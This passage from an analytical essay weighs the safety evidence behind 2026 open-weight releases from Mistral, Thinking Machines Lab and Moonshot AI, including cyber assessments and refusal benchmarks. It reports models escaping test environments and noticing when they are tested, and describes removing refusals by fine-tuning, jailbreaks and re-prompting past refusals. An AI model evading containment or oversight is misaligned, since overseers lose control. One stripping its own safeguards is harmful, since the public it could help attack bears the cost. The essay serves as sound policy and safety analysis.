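Mistral's failing grade matters more than its exact rank. Only 0.14 points separate it from DeepSeek, the institute keeps individual grades confidential, and a small change in the experts' priorities could reverse the order of the two labs. Mistral's gap to Meta, almost a full grade point, is much harder to dismiss.

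### Whether the index marks companies down for openness

At least one indicator puts labs that release open weights at a disadvantage, because it covers protection against fine-tuning that disables a model's safeguards, which no lab can reliably provide for public weights. The indicator on watermarks is also difficult for open models to meet. Another indicator favors these labs because it rewards companies for supporting outside safety research, including by giving access to models, and publishing weights gives everyone access.

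The fine-tuning and watermark indicators can't account for Mistral's result. Both belong to the current harms domain, and the overall score is a plain average of six domains. Even if Mistral scored zero for current harms solely because its models are open, raising that score to a C, which is what OpenAI got, would lift its overall score from 0.33 to about 0.66, which is level with xAI and still an F.

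The other open developers' grades support the same conclusion. Z.ai and Alibaba publish weights, and both got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI. So an open lab can do tolerably well in the domain where openness is the biggest disadvantage.

Mistral's complaint is fairer for safety frameworks, where the experts look for deployment safeguards and continuous monitoring, which a lab mostly can't apply to downloaded weights. But a lab can write a framework that accounts for this, as Reflection did with its Open Safety Framework, and Z.ai has co-written one specifically for open weights. Mistral had no framework, so the reviewers could not have judged one unfairly.

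### A framework promised and not published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Mistral, committed to publishing frameworks for managing severe risks. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the evaluator that advised OpenAI on gpt-oss, lists twelve companies that had published such policies as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Mistral is not on the list. The Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral in June 2026, and none appears to have followed by early December. Mistral may have an internal one, perhaps to satisfy European Union rules, but outsiders can't hold the company to it without being able to read it.

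Mistral has no policy on METR's list, although some of the policies there are quite modest. Only nine of the twelve set thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous enough to require new protections. Cohere's and NVIDIA's emphasise risks specific to particular uses rather than catastrophes. xAI's has thresholds and conditions for halting a deployment, but METR doesn't count it among the policies that say when development should stop, or among those that commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

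The Seoul promise was meant to bind its signatories. In the index, however, the experts gave companies without a framework a slightly higher grade in that domain for having signed safety commitments. One reviewer called such commitments generic.

### Outside tests of Mistral's models

Other people can test Mistral's models whether or not the company publishes anything, and their results don't depend on paperwork.

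In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language, a state research body, reported on how easily 60 language models repeat Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes the method. The researchers asked the models 75 questions in three languages, covering 14 propaganda narratives. The questions were phrased in neutral, biased or manipulative ways. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5. Disinformation experts at Propastop checked the scores.

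According to The Decoder, Mistral's models, including the then-new Medium 3.5, placed in the bottom third. Desmarais (2026) reports in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* that the institute deemed all four Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda.

Anthropic's models scored highest in a test marked by an Anthropic model, which may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Such a bias could have raised Claude's score, but it doesn't easily explain why Mistral trailed so many other companies, especially as human experts had checked the marking. Openness doesn't explain it either, because NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, another open model, was close behind Claude. The result matters particularly to Mistral's customers, since European governments that want independence from American suppliers probably don't want a chatbot that repeats the Russian government's version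 of events.

The public evidence on weapons is older and weaker than the evidence on propaganda. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers two Mistral models that read images as well as text, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B. It found them 60 times more prone than GPT-4o and a Claude model to produce material on the sexual exploitation of children, and 40 times more prone to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

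Enkrypt AI sells security for AI systems, so alarming results help its sales. Ratios like these also look larger when the comparison models almost never fail. If a rival gave a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, a model 60 times as likely to do so would still refuse 94% of the time. Enkrypt also compared downloadable models with hosted ones, whose providers can add filters. That comparison is fair for someone choosing a product, but it doesn't show whether a model was badly trained to refuse or just lacked a filter.

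Neither test measures what Large 4 could do with its refusals removed. Mistral was in the best position to test this because it had given governments and security companies a version with reduced moderation before the release.

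## Thinking Machines Lab: a release with published tests

Reflection and Mistral published strong models without reporting what those models could do after someone trained out their refusals. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on its first two language models before releasing them in July 2026, and disclosed the test in the model card published with the weights. It gave hardly any of the results as numbers, so outsiders know what the lab tested and concluded but can check little of the evidence for its conclusions.

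### Two models and an essay

The larger model, Inkling, came out on 15 July under Apache 2.0. It has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and accepts text, images and audio. In its launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab conceded that stronger open and closed models were available and recommended Inkling as a base for customers to adapt. Adapting models is a large part of the lab's business. Its Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models that stay on the lab's servers.

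The lab previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on the same day but held back its weights until testing was complete, as Willison noted at the time in *Inkling* (2026). It published them on 30 July. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the model performs comparably to Inkling at about a quarter of the size. More people can run the smaller model, including people who might misuse it, because its compressed version needs only one top-end graphics processor, while the compressed Inkling needs at least four.

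The essay that explains the lab's reasoning, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, is dated 31 July, one day after the second set of weights, so nobody outside the lab could have used its rule to judge either release beforehand. The tests came before the essay, though. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), dated 15 July, already mentions copies with their refusals suppressed and states the conclusion the lab drew from them.

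### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines opposes releasing weights indiscriminately because it does not know whether capable open models will help defenders more than attackers. Its rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step and widen access only when the evidence allows. This requires evidence before release, so a lab that hadn't tested its model could not publish the weights, however harmless it believed the model to be.

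The evidence has to cover both the model and what the lab calls the ecosystem, the society that will live with the model. For the model, the lab asks which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can access it, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. For the ecosystem, it asks whether organisations can patch their systems in time or catch an attack in progress, and whether researchers have built tools that help them. The same model could therefore be too risky to publish today but safe enough later if the defences improve.

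### What the lab tested

The lab ran three sets of its own evaluations. The first tested what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered harmful requests in general, including tasks that involve tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The lab reports that the two models' results on all three were in line with those of other open-weight models.

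The Inkling card and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) report few safety scores. The most informative come from FORTRESS, which mixes adversarial requests on dangerous subjects with benign ones.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous requests handled safely (FORTRESS) | Harmless requests answered (FORTRESS) | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) |
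|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 63.8% | 87.2% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 64.7% | 89.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 86.3% | 90.1% | 55.4% | 87.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 82.7% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 64% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 32.0% | 99.2% | 61.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 84.6% | 92.6% |

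Open models handled between about a third and more than four fifths of the dangerous requests safely, so almost any score would be in line with other open models. Inkling did well and refused few harmless requests, whereas Claude Fable 5 refused nearly half of the harmless requests. StrongREJECT, the other refusal test in the cards, doesn't distinguish between the models, since all of them scored above 97%. The lab acknowledges that both its models still sometimes comply when a user makes a harmful request indirectly or through role-play, and it advises companies to put a filter around the model.

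Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling before the release:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break the lab's own written rules of behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
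- Apollo Research looked for loss-of-control behaviour: scheming, sabotage, and whether the model notices that it is being tested.

This is a sensible division of labour and more outside testing than most labs have reported for an open release. But the lab reports all four sets of findings in one sentence. It writes that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models "or, where relevant" did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker. Readers can't tell which half applies to which tester, or whether any tester added a caveat.

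Apollo's usual practice suggests what a fuller account might have contained. On its website, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a list with a short finding for each model it has assessed for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Some are unflattering. Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark noticed it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen, and it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026 the list had no entry for Inkling. The lab's contract may simply not have provided for one. Still, Apollo warned in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that testing a model only from the outside is becoming less reliable as models learn to recognise tests. Thinking Machines doesn't say how deep Apollo's access to Inkling was.

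In its worst-case test, modelled on OpenAI's, the lab ran compliant copies of both models through its weapons and hacking evaluations. It concluded that the copies gave no new help with such tasks and were comparable to existing open models. It didn't publish scores for this test, name the comparison models or say how much fine-tuning it had done. OpenAI's researchers had covered all three in detail.

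The copies also simulated an attacker less well than OpenAI's did, because the lab describes training them only to comply, not to excel at biology or hacking. This omission matters more for Inkling than for most models, because the lab promotes it on how well people can specialise it. Someone who wants a hacking assistant would train it on hacking, just as other customers train it for their own tasks.

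The lab's few sentences about its worst-case test are weak evidence in its favour, because a careless lab could have written them without doing the work properly. Naming four outside testers is better evidence, since any of them could contradict a false account, and a lab that had ignored their findings would be taking a risk. That assumes the testers are free to speak, and METR, for one, needed OpenAI's approval for what it published about gpt-oss.

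The documentation on training data is thin. Willison found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American lab, and the separate summary of the training data shorter still, with "almost nothing of interest in it". AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, graded that summary C+. The card mentions filtering "to advance safety or other objectives" but not what the lab removed or how much. The omission is surprising because the lab counts filtering among its main research interests.

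### Were equal models already downloadable?

The lab concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what existing open models posed. That conclusion depends on whether people could already download something as dangerous.

In July, an attacker could almost certainly have got more help with hacking from GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, than from Inkling. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on leading open models that summer. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model tested, and on 70 short hacking tasks it did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI hadn't tested Inkling, but on command-line work, which makes up much of hacking, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%.

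DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards would not have given that attacker a reason to choose Inkling either. The model occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

The claim is harder to check for biology because the lab has not published its biology scores. Inkling scores slightly below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on general science questions, and gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. If the same holds for Inkling, the lab is right, but this is an inference from a different model.

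The lab writes in its essay that staying below the most dangerous open models is "important but not sufficient", and that it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its capacity for customisation or its accessibility could make existing dangers easier to use. This is the right question to ask about Inkling-Small, which is cheap to run. The lab answers it by repeating that models of comparable or greater strength can already be downloaded, which addresses their strength but not how easy they are to misuse. Its model card has better evidence. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters to Inkling-Small's 276 billion, uses 13 billion per token to its 12 billion, gets the same score on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, and handled only 32% of the dangerous FORTRESS requests safely. So a malicious user with a small budget already had an equivalent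 that was easier to abuse.

Audio is the one area where the "already downloadable" claim looks doubtful. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, the only open rival with audio scores in the Inkling-Small card, scored 30.4% on one audio test, compared with 54.9% for Inkling-Small. Better audio understanding might help someone sift through thousands of intercepted phone calls, though it doesn't help anyone make a pathogen. The lab doesn't discuss uses like searching intercepted calls.

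### The stages, and who went through them

Defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but anyone with access could misuse it. The lab handles this tension by widening access gradually.

| Stage | Who gets the model | What the lab hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Limited API access | A few trusted defenders | Time to find weaknesses and patch systems before attackers have the model |
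| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Specialised tools that detect or block attacks |
| Vetted research access | Safety researchers, who can examine the weights | Knowledge of how safeguards fail and what the model can do at its worst |
| Monitored public access | The general public, through the provider | A view of how people misuse the model while the provider can still step in |
| Open weights | Anyone | Independent use, study and modification |

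The order isn't fixed, and a model doesn't have to reach the last row. For limited access, the lab points to Anthropic, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare their defences first. For fine-tuning, it cites the team that won the US defence research agency's AI Cyber Challenge with a model it had trained to find and fix software flaws.

Its argument for vetted research access is odder. The lab observes that scientists know how shallow refusal training is (a change along a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove it) only because they could study open weights directly. This is a good argument for open weights, but it doesn't show that a handful of approved researchers would have discovered the same thing.

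The lab argues that hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness, though it concedes that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than a plain API. The lab also sells hosted fine-tuning. Its rule of putting this paid service between the API and the free download may be a good one, but the lab gives up nothing by following it, so outsiders can't infer much from its doing so.

The lab did none of this with Inkling. It made the weights and fine-tuning on Tinker available on the same day, and the only early access it mentions was for its four testers. The lab could fairly reply that its rule allows releasing a model directly as open weights when the evidence supports it, and that nobody needs a head start against a model weaker than those attackers already have.

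The lab first used the stages for a new model in November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that this much more capable model would start on Tinker "with closed weights", following the approach in the essay. Open weights would come the next week, once outside safety testing was complete. Park (2026) confirmed on the Korean PyTorch forum on 7 November, in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*, that the weights weren't yet on Hugging Face.

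This is a real improvement on July, because a model on Tinker can still be withdrawn. But the lab let customers fine-tune the model while outside testers were still at work, and it set a date for releasing the weights before the testing was finished, much as Reflection and Mistral had done. A week might be enough for a tester to raise an alarm, but no hospital or power company will patch its systems in a week because a new model has appeared on a fine-tuning service.

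### Many small steps

OpenAI's researchers worry that a series of small increases in danger could add up. Suppose the best open model scores 20 on some scale of danger, and every lab treats an increase of up to 4 points as immaterial. After ten releases, each scoring 4 points above the one before, the best open model scores 60, even though every lab followed its rule and truthfully said that its model added little.

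A release raises the baseline this way only if the model is at or near the top. A model clearly weaker than the best one available doesn't change the maximum, and Inkling seems to have been such a model for hacking. The word "comparable" causes a problem because it covers models slightly better than the best existing one as well as slightly worse. Beam, for example, came first on the pathogen test by a negligible margin.

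Releases also raise the baseline by helping other labs train new models, an effect that no marginal-risk test measures. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the lab used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final phase of training. Inkling's outputs can help the next lab in the same way.

The standard of comparison for open models changed quickly in 2026. AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day after Inkling and promised the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so the standard was changing between the two Inkling releases. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*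 (2026) reports a score of 31 for Inkling 2 Small on its general index, 18 points above the three-month-old Inkling-Small. On a test of automating office-type work, Inkling 2 Small scored 46%, compared with 5% for Inkling-Small.

That is a huge jump over the open models of July. On DeepSWE, the programming test, Inkling 2 Small beats Kimi K3 by 72.1% to 68.5%. It is unremarkable among the open models of November, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 77.0% on the same test and, as Park points out, is also slightly ahead on the general index. The argument that justified Inkling would therefore also justify a far stronger model three months later.

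The lab partly answers this objection by also considering, under its rule, whether society is ready, rather than relying on comparison alone. It also accepts that its approach "will need to change" as its models approach the frontier. In principle this is the right fix, because another lab's release of a similar model doesn't show that defenders can cope with that level of ability.

The lab's evidence that society was ready for Inkling was that defenders "are already contending with models at or above this level". This repeats the comparison with other models, and it doesn't show that defenders are succeeding. AISI looked at some of the same models and concluded that defenders had only a short window to prepare. If the existence of equally capable models counts as proof of readiness, the readiness test can never stop a release that passes the comparison, so the rule has only one test when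 it should have two.

OpenAI's case for gpt-oss was stronger on this point because it also relied on a fixed limit, the "High" level of its framework. Thinking Machines names no such limit. The lab could also compare each new model with the open models available on one fixed date, which would show the total effect of many small steps.

The lab was right that withholding Inkling would probably have protected nobody. The objection is to the rule, which the lab wants to use for stronger models, and not to Inkling's release.

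### What the lab left undefined

The lab is frank that its essay is "not a complete release standard". It lists what it hasn't settled:

- what evidence should justify moving a model from one stage to the next;
- how uncertainty about that evidence should affect the decision;
- what change in capability or accessibility should pause the process;
- how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready.

These are most of the decisions that such a rule is meant to settle. Two labs could sincerely choose "the most open option the evidence supports" and do opposite things with the same model. Thinking Machines promised a more detailed framework, with evaluations, criteria for access and stop conditions, but gave no date. It appears not to have published one by early December 2026, and when it staged the release of Inkling 2 Small in November, it referred readers back to the July essay. So when it announced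 that it would release the weights days after the outside tests, nobody outside the lab could say which findings would have led it to withhold them.

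## Moonshot AI's Kimi K3: government testers and an open-weight model

Inkling's outside testers reported to the lab, which passed on their findings in one sentence. Kimi K3 is a good test of the claim that openness brings scrutiny, because two government bodies published their own findings while its weights were still private. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched K3 as a hosted model.

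### What the two institutes found

Nobody outside Moonshot could download the model yet, so UK AISI and CAISI apparently tested a hosted copy. They don't name the host or describe the terms of their access, but they say the hosting arrangement limited them to some of their cyber tests.

They report two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

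| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly ahead of the best earlier open model but far behind the closed ones. It trailed the closed models most on the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 achieved it on none.

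K3 finished the simulated network in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gives it a way in and tells it to. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that K3 can finish the network but is weak evidence of how often it would. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

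The institutes report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, but they give no refusal rate. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*, puts "without pushback" in quotation marks, though the phrase doesn't appear in the institutes' text.

This finding is compatible with the comparison Mistral published in October, in which K3 refused 94% of malicious hacking requests, although the two seem to conflict. Most requests in public refusal tests are obviously malicious, whereas the technical tasks in a test of ability probably look like ordinary security work. The institutes' result is the more worrying of the two because real attackers also have no reason to reveal their intentions.

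### What the findings changed

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as planned. Four days was too little time to retrain the model, so the company could only delay the release or go ahead, and the institutes didn't recommend either. Their figures could support either choice, because K3 added little to what the best closed models could do but was much more capable than the models people could already download. The rising-baseline objection is about this second kind of increase.

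K3's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Companies that sell access to K3 as a service may need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain sizes must carry Moonshot's branding. These conditions protect the maker's business, as Meta's and Mistral's do, but the licence doesn't address the testers' findings.

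The first visible change came three months later, when Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. The company said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that its stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

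Moonshot also measured the effect of the cuts, which few labs that filter their data have done. On its in-house test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. So the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also reports scores of 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open model, and 33.3% for the original K3 on the same test.

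These numbers are better evidence of care than anything Moonshot did in July. K3.1 Pro came second on this test, but it would have beaten DeepSeek's model without the cuts. Mistral's vice-president called Large 4 the best open model for cybersecurity that month, so Moonshot gave up a strength that a competitor thought worth advertising. But the filtered model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, whose abilities had alarmed people in the summer.

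If the "absolute frontier" in the stated aim includes closed models, a lab could meet the aim while indefinitely publishing models that are better and better at hacking, as long as some closed model stayed ahead.

Moonshot may have had other reasons for the cuts. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and Callahan reports that the US Treasury Secretary had signalled possible sanctions. A lab facing possible sanctions would want to look responsible whatever its testers had found. China also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools about a week before the K3.1 Pro announcement, but that was probably too late to affect how Moonshot trained the model. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the government assessment contributed to the cuts.

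The cuts may also be easy to reverse. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training after pretraining. If so, the new model presumably retains whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data before pretraining. Even so, AISI reported in October that filtering the pretraining data of open protein models was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

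TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights came out on schedule in early November. Outsiders can now try to restore what Moonshot removed and see how much work it takes. They can't check the 9.5-point effect of the cuts, because that would also require the uncut version.

### Who used the weights

The institutes finished the best-known assessment of K3 before anyone could download its weights, and the testing needed only a hosted copy. Moonshot's promise to release the weights may still have attracted the testers, because AISI was already tracking the strongest open models.

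Access to the weights would have helped them, though. In July AISI said it intended to run K3 through the same tests as other open models once the weights were out, and having its own copy would have freed it from the constraints of somebody else's hosting. By late November its blog listed no such follow-up. AISI, one of the best-equipped testers in the world, may have run the tests without publishing the results, or it may not have run them in the four months it had the weights.

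The security company Irregular, which also assessed Beam, did run K3 on machines under its own control. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests. K3 did well on bounded technical tasks. It was the first open model Irregular had seen solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. In open-ended research into real targets, K3 made progress but had no verified success.

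Irregular ranked the models in the same order as the governments did, with K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the strongest closed models. Advocates of openness have this kind of check in mind. Irregular could run any test it chose, and Moonshot could not block a prompt or swap the model partway through.

A second firm, Frontier Security, reported in August that K3 had left a test environment meant to contain it, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently reported similar escapes by their own models, whereas an outside firm reported K3's, and Moonshot did not immediately comment. People may therefore learn about such a fault even if an open lab stays silent, though they might also have learned of this one through the hosted service.

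On 22 July a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, meaning that it had trained K3 on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the copied model refused hacking requests, leaving few useful outputs to copy. The weakness would then not be evidence about Moonshot's caution. Publishing the weights couldn't settle this accusation or the one about Moonshot's chips, because weights offer at best hints about whose outputs went into the training and hold no record of the chips used.

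K3 is also an unusually favourable case for the scrutiny argument, because it was the strongest open model in the world when it appeared and governments were arguing about it. Grok 2 got a few thousand downloads a month and no comparable attention. Even K3 is too large for most university groups to run, let alone fine-tune, since the download is about 1.56 terabytes and the model uses 104 billion parameters at a time.

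### What outsiders can learn about a closed model

Closed models also get a good deal of scrutiny, including jailbreak tests that don't require the weights. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, including tests of 54 for resistance to chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks. GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model that OpenAI released in November, was jailbroken in 1.4% of single attempts on the chemical test. In July FAR.AI, one of Inkling's testers, ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

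| Access | Example | What outsiders can measure | Who can stop the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | FAR.AI's ranking | The model and the provider's filters together | The provider |
| Invitation | Government tests of US models with system-level safeguards off | What the model can do without the filters | The provider |
| Downloaded weights | Irregular's tests of K3 | The model alone, and any altered copy | Nobody, if the tester can afford the hardware |

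API access limits what evaluators can learn about a model's capabilities. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt, the API returned a refusal, and the evaluator had to count the task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 before launch, saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. The public had no access to Mythos 5, Fable 5's stronger counterpart.

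Invited testers get more access. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which requires the provider's cooperation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of a model before release. Anthropic said that outside evaluators used its API with a setting that kept it from storing their tests, and the testers shared summaries of their early findings so that the company could try to reproduce them.

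Inviting testers before release can do more for safety than leaving them to download the weights afterward, because the lab still has time to act on what they find. This access also depends on the lab's goodwill, and the lab may control what the testers publish, as METR's work on gpt-oss showed. The governments testing K3 published their findings before the weights came out, but Moonshot doesn't appear to have acted on them before the release.

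The biggest difference is that Anthropic could fix its model for every user once a fault was found. The June order against Fable 5 was a response to a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic addressed the problem and restored the model on 1 July. Moonshot responded to concerns about K3's hacking ability with a different model, but anyone who prefers the July weights can keep them.

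### What a refusal score measures

In December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched the Safety Index, which has five tests that mix harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The first share gets more weight, but a model that refused everything would not come first. The index covers only harms that nearly everybody condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out bias and other matters of judgement.

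One of the five tests has the same name as Reflection's own suite, Iris, and Reflection is one of the index's partners. Beam's training gave it an advantage on that suite, so its result on this test may overstate its ability.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' APIs and runs open models locally without filters. This imitates a motivated attacker, who would download the model and leave the filters out. The choice is sensible, but the index ends up comparing closed models plus any API filters with open models alone, so it matters that Artificial Analysis also checks separately whether a refusal came from the API or from the model itself.

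For example, suppose a hypothetical model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the provider's filter catches 15 of the 20 it would have answered. A tester who uses the API counts 95 refusals, while one who runs the published weights locally counts 80. The difference comes entirely from the filter, since the model's training is the same in both tests.

This probably explains part of the gap between open and closed models in such rankings. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models fared worst in a comparison of how models behave as agents. That result matters to a company choosing which model to install, but it is weaker evidence about how carefully the labs trained their models.

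Comparing open models only with each other removes the problem. Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, compared 15 of them in December. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena gave every model the same 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, five times each, in an environment cut off from the internet. Other models then judged whether the model had helped.

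On average, the models complied with about 15% of attempts. Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by K3.1 Pro at 8.4%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%. These differences are too large to be due to chance and suggest that Thinking Machines and Moonshot worked harder on refusals than some of their competitors.

Arena also measured how often a model complied at least once in five tries, and the average rose to 28.8%. This figure is more relevant for a downloaded model because the user can keep retrying indefinitely.

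Even the higher figure applies only if the user leaves the model as it is. Fine-tuning the models to comply would bring the 3.6% and 44.2% figures to roughly the same level, because it would remove the training that separates the two models. It would leave their knowledge and capabilities, which a refusal score doesn't measure and which refusals can hide, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss showed.

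## Whether publishing weights counts for or against a lab

Because Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Irregular could run any test it liked on the model, and anyone else could train its refusals away. Hardly anybody disputes either fact, but people disagree about what the decision to publish shows about the lab. Advocates of openness count it in the lab's favour, and many safety researchers count it against. Some policy researchers look instead at the evidence the lab had when it decided, while others think the decision mostly follows from business plans and the law.

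### Openness as a point in the lab's favour

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024), which argued for comparing an open model with its substitutes, also makes a well-known academic case for openness. It says openness gives more people a say in what models may do, lets scientists study them, and leaves fewer products dependent on the same few companies. The paper also reviews the research on misuse and finds it too thin to show how much risk open models add. Reflection and Mistral make similar arguments for openness to their customers.

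The most relevant of these benefits for judging a lab is that outsiders can check its claims. A lab that has published its weights can't refuse a critic access or quietly change the model after the critic finds a fault. Another team can rerun the test two years later on the same model, which is often impossible with hosted models, because providers update and retire them. Casper and colleagues, who write mostly about the risks of open models, credit DeepSeek's release of R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. So a lab that exaggerates how often its model refuses dangerous requests risks being caught.

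Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that openness alone does not make generative AI ethical or lawful. He adds that open releases often make unlawful conduct easier without breaking the hold of the dominant companies. That continued hold bears on the argument about dependence, because a bank that downloads Large 4 no longer depends on Mistral's goodwill but probably still rents or buys its processors from one of a few suppliers.

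More basically, publishing weights can benefit the public without showing that the lab was careful. Outsiders can measure what a published model does, but they can't learn from the weights what the lab's staff knew when they published it, or whether they held back other models. Irregular's tests of K3 give us information about K3 but almost none about what Moonshot had checked before release. Openness to scrutiny is therefore better evidence that a lab is honest about its model than that it was careful with it.

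### Openness as a point against it

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A lab that takes its mistakes seriously should want to be able to correct the ones it hasn't found yet, and publishing the weights removes most of that ability.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For text models, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer would have worked, so the demonstration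 doesn't establish that the model would help an attacker.

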